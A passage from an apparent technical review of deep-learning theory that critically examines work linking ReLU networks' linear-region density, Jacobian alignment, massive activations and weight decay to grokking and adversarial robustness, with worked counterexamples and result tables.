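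The formula applies only inside the linear region around x, and a whole network cannot be this robust in general. Two images of equal length less than 60° apart are closer to each other than to the all-zero image, so if they have different labels, the network's answer must change before the attacker has moved a distance of ‖x‖. Alignment does not certify robustness without a guarantee that the region is large.

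Walker and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Jacobian alignment causes grokking. Their training method, GrokAlign, adds a penalty on the norm of the Jacobian at the training inputs. They tested it on a convolutional network without biases, using 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, and measured adversarial accuracy using AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255. Alignment and adversarial accuracy both rose with the penalty, but with weight decay alone, alignment stayed low and adversarial accuracy declined as training went on. Long training with squared error therefore does not always produce delayed robustness in a network of this kind.

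The experiment does not separate the effect of alignment from the effect of smaller slopes, because the penalty also reduces the gradient directly. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained substantial robustness by penalising the gradient of the loss without any alignment term.

An experiment on MNIST gives better causal evidence, though only about generalisation. With enlarged starting weights, the network generalised when a penalty minimised the Jacobian norm, but not when a modified penalty kept it high. Minimising the norm also brought the network to 85% test accuracy in 7.56 times fewer steps with cross-entropy, and 1.69 times fewer with squared error. Minimising it did not speed up a transformer trained in the standard way on modular addition. The team suggests that the transformer was learning an algorithm that does not fit the aligned-Jacobian account.

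In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) report speed-ups of 1.5 to 20 times on five tasks with fully connected networks, including modular addition. They limit the theory to "sparse" data, for which a suitably aligned model can change its loss on each training example independently. On a subset of MNIST, alignment decreased as they added more data augmentation. Since augmentation usually helps networks generalise, alignment is unlikely to be a general sign of generalisation.

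### Massive activations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for region migration. Massive activations are a few entries in a network's hidden representation (the list of numbers passed from one layer to the next) that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in language models, and Fahradyan and colleagues also found them in image classifiers with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so carry large entries forward through the network.

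A neuron switches where w·x + b = 0, where x is now the representation entering its layer. If one entry x_k is much larger than the others, it can fix the sign of w·x + b, and small changes to x will not switch the neuron. Write x₋ₖ and w₋ₖ for the vectors without entry k, and choose a number η between 0 and 1. The proposition assumes that

‖x₋ₖ‖ < η|x_k| and |w_k| > η‖w₋ₖ‖ for every neuron in the layer.

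The representation is then more than δ away from every neuron's boundary if, for every neuron,

|x_k| > (δ‖w‖ + |b|) / (|w_k| − η‖w₋ₖ‖)

Suppose w_k = 0.1, ‖w₋ₖ‖ = 1, b = 0 and η = 0.05. An entry larger than 1.005/0.05, or about 20, keeps the representation a distance of at least 1 from that neuron's boundary.

The assumption about every neuron is strong, since with random weights and a representation of 768 entries, about 2% of neurons would violate it even for η = 0.001. The bound still holds for the other neurons, so a massive activation can lower local complexity without removing every nearby boundary.

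A theorem extends the result to a network of fully connected ReLU layers with residual connections. A neighbourhood of the input can grow by a factor of up to 1 + α in each layer, where α is the largest norm of any layer's weight matrix. With α = 1, the neighbourhood can be 2,048 times as wide when it reaches the twelfth layer, where the entry in the example would have to exceed about 41,000. The largest activations in the trained networks were about 15,000 in a ResNet18, 6,000 in a GPT and 2,000 in a vision transformer.

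The theorem does not cover attention or normalisation layers, so it does not apply directly to transformers. Layer normalisation rescales each representation to a standard size before it reaches the neurons, which limits how large any entry can be. The theorem also gives no minimum distance to the decision boundary.

### Tests with AutoAttack

Fahradyan and colleagues used AutoAttack to measure robustness while training networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet) and Shakespeare's text. As training went on, the largest activations grew, local complexity near the data fell and adversarial accuracy rose. Batch normalisation had prevented delayed robustness, but the layer normalisation used in the transformers did not.

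These results make it less likely that delayed robustness is only an artefact of PGD, but the attacks made only small changes to the images. For the ResNet18 and the vision transformers, each pixel could change by at most 0.0025. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is less than one step on the 0-to-255 scale and about a twelfth of the usual limit of 8/255. The results therefore don't confirm the high adversarial accuracies that Humayun and colleagues reported for much larger changes.

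The gradient-based attacks used only ten steps, with five restarts, whereas Qin and colleagues' strongest attack used 200 steps. Square Attack ran only on images, so the text results lack its check for masked gradients.

The team also studied Pythia, a family of language models with saved versions from throughout training. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, massive activations, lower local complexity and higher adversarial accuracy again appeared together, but relatively early, soon after accuracy had levelled off. The team attributes the early timing to the much larger training set, in line with the earlier result that migration happens earlier with more data. Adversarial accuracy may also have risen partly because the model was still learning to predict the next token, since a prediction can only stay correct under attack if it was correct beforehand.

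### Removing the massive activations

To test for a causal link, Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations in trained networks to zero and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen activations. They measured consistency, the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack.

| Network | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
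|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | 4 largest | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
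| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

Removing the largest activations raised local complexity in all three networks. This is direct evidence that these activations help keep region boundaries away from the data. In a fully connected network with residual connections trained on MNIST, setting the dominant activation to zero also increased the number of regions on a slice of the last layer's input space from 3,083 to 4,558.

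The evidence that higher local complexity reduces robustness is weaker, because the same change damages the networks in other ways. The GPT's accuracy fell from 63.48% to 25.98% without any attack. A damaged network may have smaller gaps between its scores, which would make its predictions easier to change regardless of where its region boundaries are. Measuring consistency instead of adversarial accuracy avoids counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, but does not correct for these smaller gaps.

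The random control does not solve this problem, because a typical activation is so small that removing it hardly changes the representation. In earlier work that the paper cites, setting massive activations to zero severely harmed language models, but replacing them with their average values made almost no difference. Reducing the activations only as far as accuracy stays the same, and then measuring local complexity and robustness, would therefore be a fairer test of the proposed mechanism.

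Massive activations also cannot be the only cause of region migration. In a fully connected network without residual connections, these activations appeared in the first layer and faded in later ones. Humayun and colleagues observed migration in plain fully connected and convolutional networks, which have no residual connections to carry a large activation forward.

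## Patel and Montúfar's theorem on region density and variation

Humayun and colleagues saw region boundaries move away from the data late in training while adversarial accuracy rose, but they had no theory to connect the two. Patel and Montúfar try to supply one. They define local complexity as an expected density of region boundaries, which they can calculate from the network's gradients, and prove an inequality between this density and the function's average steepness. The inequality's correction terms are largest when the boundaries are far from the data, as they are after region migration.

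### Averaging over noisy biases

The density of boundaries at an input x is the amount of boundary inside a small ball around x, divided by the ball's volume, in the limit as the ball shrinks. With one input dimension, the amount of boundary is the number of kinks, and with two it is a length. This density isn't useful for a network with fixed parameters, because it is zero at almost every input. Any x that is not on a boundary has some ball around it that contains no boundary.

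Patel and Montúfar therefore add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the biases and take the expected amount of boundary in the ball. The noise spreads each boundary into a band. Their local complexity, LC, averages the resulting density over the data distribution.

Patel and Montúfar also think that an average over nearby parameter settings is more meaningful than a count at one setting, and it is easier to calculate. They add noise only to the biases because changing a bias shifts a boundary without turning it. In an example with two inputs, adding noise to the weights as well gave a similar picture.

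### The formula

Let z(x) be a neuron's weighted sum before the bias b is subtracted, so that the neuron switches where z(x) = b. Then

LC = Σ E[ ‖∇z(x)‖ · ρ(z(x)) · 1(the neuron affects the output at x) ]

where the sum runs over all hidden neurons and ρ is the probability density of the neuron's noisy bias. The factor ρ(z(x)) measures how likely the noise is to put the boundary at x. The gradient norm converts from units of bias to distance in the input space. If z rises by 10 per unit of distance, a change of 0.1 in the bias moves the boundary by only 0.01, so the band is narrow and dense.

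The last factor is 1 if a path of active neurons leads from this neuron to the output, and 0 otherwise. In ReLU(ReLU(x) − 1), the inner neuron switches at 0, but the outer neuron is off there, so the output has no kink at 0 and the formula does not count that point. In a fully connected network, a neuron is cut off like this only when every neuron in some later layer is off. Patel and Montúfar found no such case while training a sufficiently wide network on MNIST.

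A single neuron, v·ReLU(wx − β), has its kink at β/w, and the density at x is |w|·ρ(wx). With w = β = 1 and σ = 0.1, the density is 3.99 at the kink, 0.54 at x = 0.8 and about 0.00001 at x = 0.5. The density integrates to 1 because the neuron has one kink.

Multiplying w and β by 10 and dividing v by 10 gives the same function, with its kink still at 1. But the density at the kink is now 39.9, and at 0.8 it is practically zero. So LC depends on both the function and how the parameters represent it. The count that Humayun and colleagues use does not change under this rescaling, because it depends only on the signs of pre-activations.

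Two bounds follow from the formula. The density ρ is never more than K = 1/(√(2π)·σ), so

LC ≤ K · Σ E‖∇z(x)‖

This upper bound does not depend on where the boundaries are. Moving them all away from the data lowers LC but does not change the bound if the gradients stay the same.

For the lower bound, choose a distance η and count only the neurons whose pre-activation is at most η in size. For these, ρ is at least c = K·exp(−η²/(2σ²)), which gives

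LC ≥ c · Σ E‖∇z(x)‖ − corrections

The corrections account for neurons that are cut off from the output and for neurons whose pre-activation is larger than η.

### The bound on total variation

Total variation, TV, is the average norm of the output's gradient over the data and the noise. It is an average sensitivity. Let L be the number of hidden layers, and let C be the largest Lipschitz constant of the part of the network that follows any one of them. The theorem is

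c · L · TV / C − corrections ≤ LC

The proof has three steps:

1. Pick a hidden layer. By the chain rule, the output's gradient combines the gradients of that layer's neurons, and the rest of the network can stretch them by at most C. The norm of the output's gradient is therefore at most C times the sum of the neurons' gradient norms.
2. This holds for each of the L layers. Adding the L inequalities and averaging over the data gives L·TV ≤ C·Σ E‖∇z(x)‖, where the sum now covers all hidden neurons.
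3. The lower bound on LC limits the sum on the right, which gives the theorem.

Comparing the tent function f with 100f shows how the theorem applies to a rescaled output layer. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, with very little noise.

| Quantity | f | 100f |
|---|---|---|
| LC | 1 | 1 |
| TV | 1 | 100 |
| C | 2.45 | 245 |
| TV / C | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The inequality remains true because C grows along with TV, so LC limits only the ratio of the two. A network with few boundaries near the data can have arbitrarily large total variation if its later layers are steep enough.

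LC does not bound even the ratio TV/C when the region boundaries are far from the data. For example, ReLU(x + 10) with inputs between 0 and 1 has its only kink at −10, so with σ = 0.1 its LC is practically zero. Its slope on the data and its TV/C are both 1. The theorem holds here only because the corrections cancel the first term. In their abstract, Patel and Montúfar describe local complexity as an upper bound on total variation, but this example shows that this is too strong without the corrections.

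A larger η does not solve the problem, because η has to exceed the typical size of a pre-activation to make the corrections relatively small, and c shrinks exponentially as η grows. Patel and Montúfar use η = 1 when they check the theorem on MNIST. With σ = 1, c would be 0.24, but with σ = 0.05, their value for a network with two inputs, c would be about 10⁻⁸⁶ and the inequality would be vacuous.

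Region migration makes this worse because, when boundaries move away from the data, the pre-activations at the data points are large compared with the noise, and the theorem no longer limits the gradients of those neurons. The theorem therefore cannot explain why a network should become flatter as its boundaries move away.

### From variation to robustness

For networks with a single input, Patel and Montúfar prove a direct link between TV and adversarial examples. If the score at x is above γ, the data density is at least q everywhere within distance ε of x, and TV ≤ qγ, then no input within that distance gets a different answer. A different answer would require the score to fall by more than γ between x and that input. Because the density there is at least q, that fall alone would make TV greater than qγ.

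This argument works only if there is data everywhere the attacker can reach. If a gap separates the classes, q is zero once the neighbourhood reaches into it, and the condition becomes TV ≤ 0. The argument also works only for one-dimensional inputs. In many dimensions, an attacker can reach a steep region that contains almost none of the data, so a classifier can have a tiny total variation and still be fragile almost everywhere, like the one discussed with Bubeck and Sellke's law.

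Patel and Montúfar also point out that small gradients near the data make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples. That is true, but the difficulty can come from gradient masking as well as from robustness, as with the two-kink function in the previous section.

A robust network does not need a low LC either. Two networks show this on Vardi and colleagues' perpendicular training examples, with 1,024 examples in d = 3,072 dimensions. One network computes the linear score w·x with two ReLU neurons. The other has a neuron ReLU(2xᵢ·x/d − 1) for each example xᵢ. Both have output weights of 1 or −1.

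| At the training examples | Linear score | One neuron per example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 2 | 1,024 |
| Gradient norm of each neuron | 0.58 | 0.036 |
| Sum of the gradient norms | 1.15 | 36.9 |
| TV with little noise | 0.58 | 0.036 |
| Perturbation needed to change the answer | 1.7 | At least 13.9 |

Every pre-activation is 1 or −1 in both networks, so the factor ρ is the same for all neurons and the densities differ only through the sums of the gradient norms. The robust network has 32 times the boundary density of the fragile one for any σ. Total variation ranks the two networks correctly by robustness, but local complexity reverses the order. Gamba and colleagues found a similar disagreement in trained networks, where wider ones had more regions near the data but departed less from a straight line.

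### Robustness and total variation on MNIST

In their main experiment on robustness, Patel and Montúfar trained a four-layer network with 200 neurons per layer on 1,000 MNIST images, starting from weights twice the usual size. Late in training, LC and TV both fell and adversarial accuracy rose, as the theory suggests.

With starting weights of the usual size, LC still fell and adversarial accuracy still rose, but TV did not fall with LC. In one such network, TV spiked late in training. Lower TV therefore cannot explain why these networks became more robust. Growth in the scores may explain why TV did not fall, because it raises TV without changing any answer.

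Patel and Montúfar attribute the rise in TV to a larger C. In each of eight runs, they estimate C as the norm of the product of the later layers' weight matrices. This norm is not a guaranteed upper bound, because weights that cancel in the product may not cancel in the network when some neurons are switched off. If the later layers compute the tent function, the product is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, although the tent's Lipschitz constant is 1. An estimate that is too low makes the theorem's left-hand side too large, so the error does not make the inequality easier to satisfy, but it leaves the explanation for the rise in TV uncertain.

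Patel and Montúfar also saw some evidence that LC fell and robustness rose on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They call these results limited because fully connected networks perform poorly on such images.

### Local rank

The local rank of a layer is the average rank of the Jacobian of its pre-activations. It counts the independent directions in which the layer's representation moves when the input changes slightly. If 200 neurons respond only to two directions in the input space, their local rank is 2.

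Patel and Montúfar prove that

LC ≤ n₀ · K · G · Σ √(local rank of layer l)

where n₀ is the number of inputs, G limits how much any layer's representation can stretch a small change, and the sum runs over the layers. With G fixed, reducing the local rank of every layer from 100 to 4 cuts the bound fivefold.

One step of the proof fails for very wide layers with few inputs. It requires the norm of a layer's Jacobian to be at least 1/n₀ of the sum of its neurons' gradient norms. With one input (n₀ = 1) and four identical neurons of slope 1, the norm is 2, but the requirement is at least 4. Replacing n₀ with the square root of the layer's width repairs the proof, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. For 200 neurons and MNIST's 784 inputs, this change also makes the bound about 55 times tighter.

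A second inequality, in the opposite direction, bounds the approximate rank, which is the number of singular values of the Jacobian above a threshold ε. The total approximate rank over all layers is at most (LC + corrections)/(cε²). The printed inequality holds for ε up to 1. For larger ε, the ε² should be replaced by ε, since a single neuron with gradient norm 2 has approximate rank 1 at ε = 2, where the printed argument gives an upper bound of ½. The corrections are the same as in the theorem on total variation, so they again dominate when boundaries are far from the data.

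To test the connection, Patel and Montúfar trained four-layer networks to map 100-dimensional Gaussian vectors to correlated two-dimensional vectors. Over six runs, the correlation between LC and approximate local rank was 0.852 in the second layer, 0.957 in the third and 0.985 in the fourth. Both quantities dropped suddenly late in training. However, because the rank threshold is fixed, smaller gradients would reduce both quantities even if the representation kept all its dimensions. On MNIST, the rank changed in a more complicated way, although its late fall roughly coincided with the second descent of LC and the rise in robustness.

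### Representation cost

To explain why training reduces LC, Patel and Montúfar consider the size of the parameters. The representation cost of a function, R, is the smallest parameter norm with which a network of the given architecture can compute it. They state that LC is at most a constant times R^L, where L now also counts the output layer.

The proof first bounds LC by the norm of the network's actual parameters, then replaces that norm with R. This step is invalid because LC depends on the parameters, while R depends only on the function. For 0.001·ReLU(x), with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 and σ = 0.1, LC is about 0.5. The same function needs a squared parameter norm of only 0.002, so the stated bound limits LC to 0.008.

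The actual parameters do give a valid bound. In layer l, the gradient norms sum to at most √n·(‖θ‖²/l)^(l/2), where n is the width and ‖θ‖ is the norm of all the parameters. Shrinking the parameters therefore lowers an upper bound on LC, though LC may be far below that bound.

*Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) notes that, for networks with one hidden layer, the representation cost is equivalent to a norm based on the total change in slope. This cost is the smallest sum of squared weights, which corresponds to weight decay. For the tent, the slope changes by 1, 2 and 1, or 4 in total. Replacing the kink at 1 with two kinks of half the size, at 0.99 and 1.01, keeps the total at 4 but adds a linear region. Minimising the representation cost therefore favours a small total change in slope, but not necessarily few regions.

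### Weight decay

The argument from weight decay to fewer boundaries near the data mixes proofs with assumptions.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| While parameters stay near their starting values, LC changes little | Proved for one hidden layer |
| Late in training, weight decay leads to the smallest parameters that fit the data with a fixed margin | Proved by Lyu and colleagues for smooth networks; a heuristic for ReLU |
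| At the global minimum of that problem, LC has an upper bound | Stated as a theorem, but training may not reach the global minimum |
| Late in training, LC is at most proportional to log(1/λ), where λ is the strength of weight decay | Informal; assumes a growth rate for the parameters |

The first two steps predict a flat stretch followed by a change, so they do not explain the early descent and ascent that Humayun and colleagues observed. Vardi and colleagues proved that solutions to the smallest-parameter problem are fragile for networks with one hidden layer and nearly perpendicular data. So even if weight decay leads a network to this minimum, and LC is low there, the network may not be robust.

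The last step implies that raising the weight decay λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 would halve the upper bound on LC. Patel and Montúfar tested this prediction on part of MNIST, using networks with a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons. With more weight decay, LC was typically lower at the end of training, and its late drop seemed to come earlier. A linear fit of final LC against the predicted bound accounted for about 70% of the variation between runs (R² = 0.697).

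In the 2024 experiments by Humayun and colleagues, weight decay sometimes sped up region migration and sometimes delayed it. The bound limits how high LC can be late in training, not when LC starts to fall, so these results do not refute it. The bound is also meant for small λ, while the MNIST experiments went up to λ = 1, where log(1/λ) is zero.

Weight decay can also change one measure without changing the other. If it halves a neuron's weights and bias, the neuron's boundary does not move, so the 2024 count stays the same. The density at the boundary falls by half, because noise of a fixed size now spreads the boundary over twice the distance. Some of the decline in Patel and Montúfar's experiment may therefore come from smaller weights rather than from boundaries moving away from the data. Computing both measures on the same networks would show how much.

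### Region counts in 2026

*Expressivity Saturation* (2026), a study of how many affine regions networks use as tasks become more complex, cites Patel and Montúfar's work. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) separately tested whether better networks have fewer regions. They trained the same basic network for 100 epochs with each of five objectives and used SplineCam to count regions on a plane through three images. The classifier and the triplet method use labels, while the other three methods are self-supervised, meaning they learn from altered copies of images without labels.

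| Method | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SimCLR | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| SimSiam | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Muthivhi and van Zyl suggest that the number and shape of regions can reliably indicate a model's performance. The table gives limited support for this. On MNIST, SimSiam and BYOL have almost the same number of regions, but their accuracies differ by more than 11 percentage points. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, the triplet network has about half as many regions as the classifier and is more accurate, while SimCLR has a tenth as many and is less accurate. The regions are also counted on a plane, so the counts leave out the gradients that enter Patel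 and Montúfar's density.
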